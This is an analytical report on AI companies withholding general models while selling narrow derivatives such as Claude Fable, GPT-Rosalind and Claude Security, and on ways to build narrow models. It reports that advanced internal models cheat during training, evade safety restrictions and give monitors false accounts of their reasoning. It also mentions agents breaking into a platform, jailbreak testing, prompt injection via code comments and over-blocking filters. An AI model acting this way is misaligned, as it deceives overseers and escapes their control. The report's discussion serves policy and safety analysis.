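# Withholding a General AI Model While Selling Narrow Systems Derived from It

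## What it means to withhold a general model and sell narrow derivatives

An AI developer can earn money from its best model without selling the model itself. It can keep the model on its own computers for its own staff and sell specialised products that it makes from the model or runs on it, such as a service that scans software for security flaws or a tool for one kind of legal work. The leading American developers already do parts of this. In November 2026, people at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models to the public, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios.

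### General models and how customers reach them

A general model is an AI model that performs well across many unrelated kinds of task. The famous AI systems of the 2010s were narrow. The programs that beat strong humans at Go and poker came from models that their makers had trained only for those games. In July 2025, Axios contrasted these systems with the general models that Google and OpenAI had each used to solve five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The companies also train models of this sort for language, coding and science. Generality makes a model commercially valuable because one model can serve lawyers, programmers and biologists. It also makes the model awkward to sell in pieces, because a lawyer who gets access to it also gets its biology capabilities.

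A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and copy the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, and no one can take them back.

Most paying customers have hosted access to a model and never see its weights. They type into a chat window, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The developer charges by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter Big Technology, describes this metered access, available to any customer, as the way the leading developers have sold their top models until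 now. Because every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer can log it, block it or cut the customer off.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a scale of model release proposed by the policy researcher Irene Solaiman. The scale runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable weights and full openness, and the developer gives up some control at every step. A company that withholds a general model and sells products made from it keeps the general model at the closed end but can place the products anywhere on the scale. It could even release a sufficiently harmless product as downloadable weights.

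A narrow derivative is any product that a company makes from or with a general model and limits to one domain. Some narrow derivatives are narrow models, which have their own weights and little ability outside their domain. Others run the full general model behind an interface that accepts only one kind of job. With a gated general model, by contrast, the company offers the general model itself and adds filters that block or reroute requests on some topics. Customers can still use the general model for any request the filters let through, which is usually nearly all of them.

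Distillation is a common way to make a smaller or more specialised model. The developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains a good part of the first one's skill at a fraction of the cost. Distillation does not require the strong model's weights, so an outsider with a paid account can attempt it too, which makes the technique a threat to the general model as well as a way to make narrow products from it. This report calls distillation without the owner's permission "extraction".

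### Using a model inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally to do valuable work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Every major model goes through a period of internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that the internal phase can also last for a model's whole life.

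Staff and customers use a model on different terms. Kwon and Casper observe that outside users get a version with refusal training, content filters and logged, limited permissions, while employees often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Inside the company, a model may also read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders can see much less of this internal use because they learn only what the company decides to disclose, whereas a public product also generates user reports, press coverage and independent research that the company doesn't control.

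Kwon and Casper's most useful point for judging the arrangement is that internal deployment affects the products that come after it. If employees use the withheld model to design experiments, write code and train its successors, it shapes everything the company later sells, including products that contain no part of it. A developer that sells only narrow tools may be getting most of the benefit of its general model through this internal use.

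A company can withhold a model without keeping its existence secret. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and described a large jump in its hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). A company can also share results obtained with a model it withholds. Mills cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude.

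### What Axios reported in November 2026

More than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They said recent gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

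Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and receives a reward for passing tests. This cheating can include getting around safety restrictions. The second is that the models are harder to monitor. Developers have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a person or a program can check it for signs of trouble. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models write out less of their reasoning and sometimes give a false account that satisfies the monitor.

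Mills describes a debate mainly about two proposals, reserving future frontier models for internal deployment and ceasing to train new ones. Near the end of her article, she mentions a solution that "some see", in which companies would offer outside access by selling limited products for enterprise work, science, mathematics and other fields. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), retelling the story, likens this to how OpenAI and Anthropic handled early deployments of their most capable models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, gives narrower products the same weight as the other two options, but Mills's wording supports only the claim that some people close to the debate favour the idea.

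Both companies replied, and neither described a plan to withhold general models permanently. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Faisal writes that neither company has announced a permanent end to public releases. In July, when the question was still mostly commercial, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had rejected the idea of hoarding the best models. Big Technology quotes him as saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

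The report is good evidence that insiders take the option seriously, but poor evidence of how many do, since its sources are anonymous and "many employees" is not a count. It is no evidence that either company has chosen the option. The companies' actual decisions look more provisional. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use Mythos, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version of a model in that class less than three months later, as Axios reported in June 2026. Its handling of a later model, Mythos 5, is a small-scale example of the arrangement: in August, it put the model inside a code-scanning service for businesses while still declining to release it for general use, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

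### Why a company would withhold, and what it could then sell

Three motives recur in discussions of withholding: preventing misuse, preventing copying, and keeping an advantage for the company's own products. All three appear in 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese account of an August 2026 report by the technology publication The Information. A company may have all three motives at once, but they are worth separating because a product that serves one can defeat another.

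Take misuse. The fear is that a customer will use the model to break into computers or to develop a biological weapon. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages for this reason, 龙 reports, with the companies approving customers one at a time. Anthropic also deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks. A company with this motive needs a product that cannot do the dangerous thing, or a customer it can trust with it. Narrowness as such is beside the point. A tool that does nothing except find security holes is very narrow and could be very dangerous, whereas a model that translates contracts would be acceptable even if the company published its weights and every rival copied them. If its filters were good enough, a gated general model would do as well, and the company would have no need of narrow derivatives. (Many of Mills's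 sources fear something else, that the models themselves will slip out of control, and restricting customers does little about that.)

Preventing copying calls for nearly the opposite approach. The danger is a rival who buys access, distils the model and offers something similar for less. A filter on dangerous topics gives hardly any protection, because a rival can acquire a model's skill at mathematics or programming through innocent questions. Protection depends more on how much a rival can learn from the product's outputs. A scanner that returns the location of a flaw gives a rival much less to train on than an assistant that writes out its reasoning at length on any subject. According to 龙, a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible. If that is right, the realistic aim is to make it slow and incomplete.

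Safety can also be a reason to prevent copying. Anthropic warned in an August 2026 risk report that a distilled model might inherit the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Advocates of open-source software answer that open models, including those distilled from Anthropic's, help developers defend themselves against attack. They cite the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

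Once models do AI research, developers have a further reason to fear copying, or even ordinary purchase. If a developer uses each generation of its model to build the next and then sells the third, a competitor can buy access to the third and use it to build a fourth without having paid for the first two. Contracts are one defence. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025 for what it called a violation. But a contractual ban works only against customers whom the developer can identify and is willing to confront.

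The remaining motive is commercial advantage. The newsletter Big Technology argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup. When several developers are level, competition pushes down the price of raw access, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of the models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is where the newsletter placed OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, might do best to keep its newest model and build products that competitors cannot match with older technology. The weakness of this argument is that a narrow lead is likely to be short, so the products would have to win their markets before other models caught up. Still, customers are already acting as if developers might take this course. The design company Canva is reportedly competing with Anthropic's own applications, and the legal AI company Harvey and the code editor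 Cursor have begun to train their own models to depend less on their suppliers.

A company that wants this advantage would ideally sell a finished application to end users. The application can be powerful and fairly broad, as long as competitors cannot build on it. Such a company would refuse to sell Canva even a harmless service that no one could copy, while a company worried about misuse would have no reason to refuse.

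That difference gives outsiders a rough way to check a developer's stated reason for withholding its model. A developer that cites misuse but denies a harmless tool only to its competitors has another reason as well. If a developer cites copying but sells any paying customer an assistant that explains its reasoning on every subject, it is either not very worried about copying or not very careful to prevent it.

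### Three tests

Whether a developer could keep this up, and for how long, depends on three questions.

1. *Does the arrangement keep general ability inside?* It fails if the "narrow" product turns out to do much more than its label suggests, if outsiders can rebuild the general model from what the product reveals, or if someone steals the weights. Stopping customers from asking about forbidden topics is not enough to pass.
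2. *Does it pay?* The company gives up the money it could have made by selling general access, and has to recover it from narrower products and from whatever the withheld model does for its own research. API sales bring both Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars, by 龙's account, and Big Technology expects that withholding the best models would demolish that income. The answer also depends on competitors, because a withheld model earns no premium once somebody else sells an equal one.
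3. *Can the law require it or forbid it?* Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which favours the company. Competition law sometimes forbids a refusal to deal, meaning a firm's decision not to supply a rival or customer. A government might obtain a consent decree, a settlement that a court or agency can enforce as an order, or impose a compulsory licence, which lets others use protected technology against the owner's wishes, usually for payment. It might also order the company to restrict a model that the company would rather sell.

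A developer could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Keeping a model internal and selling no products contains its general ability about as well as anything can, but earns nothing. A broad assistant may sell well while competitors learn from its answers. Commercial success can also lead to legal trouble. 龙 reports that Anthropic, as the leader in the API market, would face a large antitrust investigation if it held back its best technology to hinder competitors.

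## Choosing the form of the narrow derivative

Two products with the same label can leave very different amounts of a general model within a customer's reach. A "biology model" might be a small network that predicts one property of proteins and can do nothing else. It might also be a full general model with extra training in biology, which will debug a website if a customer asks. A developer has four forms to choose from:

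- a narrow model with its own weights;
- a specialist that the developer tunes from a general model and that stays broadly capable;
- a gated general model;
- an application or a finished result, where customers never query the model themselves.

A gated general model is a useful baseline for the other forms, though it is not really a narrow derivative. It is also the form in which most people have encountered Anthropic's strongest models.

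### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic started by restricting which customers could use its model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and in early June Anthropic widened the programme to more than 200 companies and governments. The model was general-purpose, so organisations that joined to secure their software received a system that could also do unrelated work, such as writing marketing copy.

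In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model at the same price. It suspended both later that month and then restored them. The difference between them is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request to Fable for signs of work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The classifiers also look for attempts at distillation and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, for work on building cutting-edge AI. When a classifier flags a request, an older general model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

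More than 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no such fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. A lawyer, or a programmer who doesn't work on security, therefore got effectively the same model. Even on flagged topics, customers still got Opus 4.8, which Anthropic called highly capable.

Fable's classifiers have a respectable record for a filter. In one of Anthropic's tests, which set them to block requests outright, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in that test was trying to get past the classifiers. Outside testers did try, in a bug bounty that ran for more than 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards generally. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief session. Anthropic conceded that it probably can't rule out such jailbreaks,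 and said it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Partly for that reason, it began keeping 30 days of customer traffic to look for attacks spread over many requests. But the classifiers restrict access to a full general model, so a successful jailbreak exposes abilities that a narrow model would never have had.

The company can also change what the gate blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that at launch the gate caught nearly every question about biology, and the over-blocking became a running joke. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifiers apply, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger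 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, which may well be true, since many of the earlier blocks were false alarms. Still, a regulator who accepted a gated model as "narrow" would be relying on a setting that the company can change within weeks and without retraining anything.

The 5.2 versions keep the basic design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, and cuts its price by a fifth. A million input tokens now cost $8 instead of $10, and a million output tokens cost $40 instead of $50. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page show that the safeguards barely reduce performance on other work. On a test of long scientific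 research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%. Companies and laboratories can now apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

All of this is meant to prevent misuse. It does little to stop a rival from studying Fable's answers on ordinary subjects, and it reserves almost nothing for Anthropic's own products.

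### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has gone further towards a specialised product with GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research that it launched in April 2026. OpenAI made the June version by further training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, on life-science data, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The extra training improved the model's biology skills and removed some refusals. Unlike GPT-5.5, it answers sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI describes the model's abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's, and for that reason published no separate results for them. A drug company that pays for the model's biology skills therefore also gets a model that can program well.

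GPT-Rosalind was mostly only modestly better at biology than the general model. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that it scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long genomics analyses, where it also used 31% fewer tokens. The widest gap was in help with laboratory protocols, where it scored 63.2% against 55.8%. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on one virology test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the April version beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of the eleven tasks in a public benchmark. With margins this small, GPT-Rosalind's value to a biologist may come more from answering questions that the general model refuses than from extra skill.

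General models can also do work that specialized models were built for. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos-class models outperformed models built specifically for protein tasks at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for this. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models bound to five different targets. A developer therefore can't count on a specialized model staying ahead of the next general model, whether its own or a competitor's.

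GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less and OpenAI did not put real-time blocking on it, so customer vetting is the main safeguard. OpenAI reviews an applicant's research purpose, governance and security, and approved organisations must limit access to authorised staff. At first, OpenAI admitted only American enterprise customers. It opened access to eligible organisations worldwide in June, ended the research preview in September, and offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories in October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

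OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. Laboratories doing frontier biology can apply for the Research tier, which includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. So OpenAI restricts access to its specialized model too, and the forms of narrow derivative are harder to distinguish in a real product line than in theory.

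Customers may also build internal research tools on GPT-Rosalind, but they may not put it in products for their own customers. This makes sense as a security measure, because a vetted laboratory could otherwise pass the model on to people OpenAI has never checked. It also prevents software companies from building rival research services on GPT-Rosalind, so the condition matters more to competitors than to biologists. OpenAI could attach the same condition to a general model, so this protection comes from the contract rather than the biology training.

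OpenAI began charging published prices on October 5. In early November, its price list had the two older Rosalind models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The general model they came from costs slightly more, at $5 and $30, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page. GPT-6 Rosalind cost $15 and $75, 50% more than GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive general model on the list. OpenAI charges a premium for its newest specialised model, but evidently not for specialisation in itself.

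The same list includes a cybersecurity model at twice Astra's price and a legal product, gpt-6-astra-law, at the same price as Astra. OpenAI calls the legal product a "configuration", which suggests that it is Astra with different settings. A buyer going by the names could easily assume that the legal and biology products are the same kind of product.

The broad specialist therefore prevents misuse only as well as the customer vetting does. It is weak against copying, because an approved customer sees full answers on any subject, and the only safeguards against training on them are a contract and some monitoring.

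### Narrow models with their own weights

A developer could hand over the weights of a narrow model without giving away general ability. It could not do so with GPT-Rosalind, whose weights would give the recipient something close to GPT-5.5. With the weights of a narrow model, customers that may be unwilling to send their data to another company, such as hospitals or defence contractors, could run it on their own computers. If the model were stolen or leaked, the developer would lose only that product.

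Anthropic's June announcement describes a good example of a narrow model made by a general one, although the company did not offer the narrow model for sale. Mythos 5 worked for more than a week with only high-level direction from people. It assembled data on millions of individual cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate machine-learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related organisms. That model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller.

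Mythos did the engineering, but the small model learned from measurements of cells, so this was not distillation. A rival who obtained the cell model would learn about cells, and perhaps pick up a clever design, but would have very little of Mythos to imitate. Kwon and Casper's argument about internal deployment also covers this kind of product, because the general model shaped it but is not contained in it.

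Of the products that customers can use freely, this form best protects the general model from being copied. However, a narrow model can still be dangerous if its subject is. A developer worried about misuse would have to vet every user of a model that could only design viral shells. This form also takes more work, because each domain needs its own data, training and testing, whereas a company can put a new filter or contract around a general model it already has. It suits tasks that a buyer can define in advance, such as sorting cells or transcribing speech, much better than open-ended work like legal advice, where a client's next question may be about tax, engineering or a family dispute.

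Meta's Llama 4 family is an imperfect precedent for withholding a large teacher model while releasing a model distilled from it. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a far larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta said it had used Behemoth as a teacher to distil Maverick. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and Meta never released it.

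The case shows that a company can get value from a teacher model it never sells, but it is a poor precedent for the rest of the arrangement. Scout and Maverick were general models that anyone could download, so Meta was withholding only a larger model, not general capability. Meta also reportedly delayed Behemoth because it was disappointing, not for reasons of safety or secrecy.

### Applications and finished results

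Customers of an application submit a job and receive a fixed kind of output. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in its code-scanning service, Claude Security, in August, and the service now runs Mythos 5.2. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, checks for new ones as the code changes, and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Customers benefit from Mythos but have no chat window for asking it about anything else.

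An organisation has to join the Cyber Verification Program to query Mythos 5.2 directly for security work, but Pogorelec reports that businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can have the same model scan their code inside Claude Security without joining. Anthropic seems to regard the restricted interface as a partial substitute for vetting. This is reasonable, since a list of flaws and their locations is less useful to an attacker than a model that will plan and carry out the whole attack. It still carries risk, because a list of flaws in widely used software is also valuable to attackers, and because customers control the code that the model reads, so someone could hide instructions to the model in a comment. How much general ability someone could extract that way depends on how strictly the service limits what it returns.

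An application serves the commercial motive well. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos found and the firm confirmed. If Mythos were available only inside Claude Security, competing scanners would have to use a weaker model.

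Selling finished results restricts access further, because outsiders cannot submit anything to the model directly. In October 2026, OpenAI posted a large set of such results, 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the company took three of them down the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore made reportable progress on about one problem in eleven.

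Readers of the manuscripts got the mathematics and learned roughly how strong the model was, but could not ask it follow-up questions. Mathematics suits this form unusually well because a reader can check a proof without trusting, or even knowing, whoever produced it. The Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Few other products can be checked so independently. A buyer of legal advice or a market forecast from an unseen model would have to rely on the seller's reputation or pay someone to redo the work. OpenAI also gave the manuscripts away, so although they are evidence that a company can deliver results without giving access to the model, they don't show whether it could support itself by selling those results.

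Drug design offers a commercial example. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, collaborates with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis. LabCritics' *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind* contrasts Isomorphic and its peers, which are building pipelines of drugs, with OpenAI, which is building a reasoning model that such pipelines can use. In a partnership like Isomorphic's, the partner pays for progress towards a medicine, and the design software can stay with the company that made it. These partnerships show that customers will buy results from a model they can't use, but they aren't an example of withholding a general model, because Isomorphic's software is a specialised system for designing drugs.

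Anthropic could move in the same direction with a general model. Its protein-design staff used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates, which the company said it was investigating. A developer that sold such candidates would see every job before the model started on it, which protects against misuse better than any filter. Rivals would be able to copy only the molecules. The drawback is that the developer would in effect have to become a drug company, with laboratories and years of waiting, and then do the equivalent in every other field where it wants to earn money.

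### Which cases really withhold a general model

A simple check for withholding is whether an outsider can ask the same weights an unrelated question. Anyone who pays can do this with Fable, but only approved organisations could with Mythos Preview. GPT-Rosalind customers can ask about anything, and everyone else can buy the general model that GPT-Rosalind's 5.5 version came from. These cases restrict topics or customers, but none of them keeps a general model inside the company.

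Claude Security is harder to classify because Anthropic also sells the same weights to the public as Fable, and withholds only the model's unfiltered ability in security and biology from most customers. By itself, Claude Security closely resembles the arrangement Mills's sources described, in which a powerful general model is hidden behind a limited commercial product. If Anthropic took Fable off the market and kept selling Claude Security, it would have the full arrangement without any new technology.

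The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts passes the check, at least while it stays unreleased, and so does Behemoth. Neither is attached to a commercial narrow product. So each part of the arrangement exists somewhere, but none of these companies has combined them.

The choice of form depends largely on how a failure would affect the developer. Filters, vetting and applications are cheap because they all reuse one set of weights, and Anthropic runs all three around the same model, but a mistake in any of them can expose the model's general abilities. A narrow model limits the damage in advance, provided that it really is narrow. Selling only finished results limits it further because customers never have access to the model.

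| Form | What the customer receives | General ability still within reach | Motive it serves best | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model with its own weights | Hosted access or the weights themselves, for one kind of task | Little, if the model is truly narrow | Preventing copying of the general model; preventing misuse only if the task is harmless | The cell-matching model that Mythos 5 trained (not on sale) |
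| Specialist tuned from a general model | Hosted access to a broad model with extra skill in one field | Nearly all of it | Preventing misuse, through vetting; contract terms can also protect the developer's own products | GPT-Rosalind |
| Gated general model | Hosted access, with a weaker model answering on some topics | Nearly all of it outside those topics, and more if a jailbreak works | Preventing misuse | Claude Fable 5 and 5.2 |
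| Application or finished results | Output of a fixed kind, such as a list of flaws, a proof or a drug candidate | Little through an application, if it limits its output strictly; none through results | Commercial advantage and preventing copying; preventing misuse if the developer screens each job | Claude Security; OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts; Isomorphic's partnerships (from a specialised system) |

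## Building a narrow model and testing how narrow it is

A developer can make a model narrow by leaving other subjects out of its training data. It can also start from its general model and distil it on one field's data, remove parts of the network (pruning) or train abilities out of it (unlearning). These shortcuts save a lot of computing, but they can leave abilities in the model that ordinary tests don't reveal.

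Most of the evidence comes from safety researchers, who usually want to remove one dangerous subject, such as virology, from a model and keep the rest. A company that sells a contract-law model instead has to remove nearly everything except contract law and the general skills needed to draft contracts, such as reading English, following instructions and adding up. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether a removed ability stays removed than on whether a developer could remove hundreds of abilities at once. Most of them also used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (weights), which is small by today's standards.

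### Training on narrow or filtered data

The obvious way to build a narrow model is to train a new one only on text from one field. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used a toy problem to show how this can fail. They gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to work out whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all sixteen digits together. Of the 40 networks they trained on the easy and hard tasks at once, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, while none of the 40 they trained on the hard task alone did.

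Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that a network with the easy tasks in its training can work out the four small answers in one layer and combine them in the next, so it never has to solve the sixteen-digit problem directly. If legal skill depends in a similar way on ordinary reading, arithmetic and some idea of how businesses work, a model that trains only on contracts may never become good at contracts. But they call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result is a reason to expect narrow training to struggle in fields that build on many simpler skills, but it doesn't show how many fields do.

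A less drastic method is to train on broad data and filter out chosen subjects. In the largest fully documented test of this method on models trained from scratch, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed any document with two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

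O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards, but it made no difference to the filtered models. This is good evidence that knowledge a model never learned is hard to add by fine-tuning. Still, the whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so an attacker with a modest budget could do much more fine-tuning.

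The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to commercial products. First, the unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it got 50% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, and they found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%. They did their main comparisons on harder versions of the test that remove such shortcuts. Second, the filtered models could still answer biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the network's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences held up against fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. So a contract model that reads well might still do useful biology for a customer who pastes in the right papers.

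Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a cleaner separation by filtering individual tokens and leaving the rest of each document in place. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in more distant subjects. The method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on much larger ones.

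Filtering is expensive because a developer can't filter data out of a model that has already learned from it, so every new narrow model needs its own full training run. Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Losing some harmless biology may not matter much to a company removing one subject, but a company keeping only one subject would find it much harder to decide which documents that subject depends on.

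### Distilling and pruning the general model

A developer can make a narrow model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the general model's answers to questions from only one field. If the smaller model starts with random weights, it has no other abilities and should mostly learn what the answers contain, but it has to learn everything from them, including how to read. The developer can instead prune the general model, removing parts that seem unimportant for the chosen field and retraining what remains to repair the damage.

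Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python code. They pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on Python, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into new, smaller networks, and trained other small networks without a teacher. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python much better than the others. Pruning may therefore be the most efficient way for a developer that already owns a general model to get a small specialist. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, and they didn't tune their training settings for each model size.

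However, a small specialist model isn't necessarily a narrow one. The experiment tested the pruned models only on Python, so it doesn't show how much history or chemistry they kept. One result suggests they kept some. After retraining, models that had lost random parts did as well as models that had lost the parts least useful for Python, so Python skill is unlikely to sit in one region of the network with everything else outside it.

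In the toy networks, Michaud and colleagues checked for remaining traces of other skills. They pruned as heavily as they could while preserving one skill, and a little retraining often brought back part of an unrelated one. They removed these traces by adding a penalty during extra training that pushes the network to use fewer neurons. On the Llama model, the same penalty slightly worsened the predictions and was less efficient than pruning and retraining.

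### Unlearning, and why it needs a fresh network

Unlearning requires the fewest resources of any method, because it needs only a small number of labelled examples and no new pretraining run. The developer fine-tunes the general model to do badly on examples of an unwanted ability and well on examples of every ability it should keep. However, the unwanted ability tends to come back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but that doing it robustly in models with downloadable weights has proved difficult.

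In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why good test results can mislead. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. Behavioural tests would have suggested that the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean, but when both models were fine-tuned on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. Imitation had taught it not to use its Korean but had not removed that knowledge from its weights.

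When Lee and colleagues trained a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean as slowly as that model did. This suggested making the general model unlearn something and then distilling it into a fresh network, which copies the behaviour without inheriting the weights where the old knowledge is stored. The procedure worked with three different unlearning methods, and also in a second set of experiments, where the model had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. It worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 1.3% on those it was supposed to lose. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the network distilled from that model was less robust to relearning.

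Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

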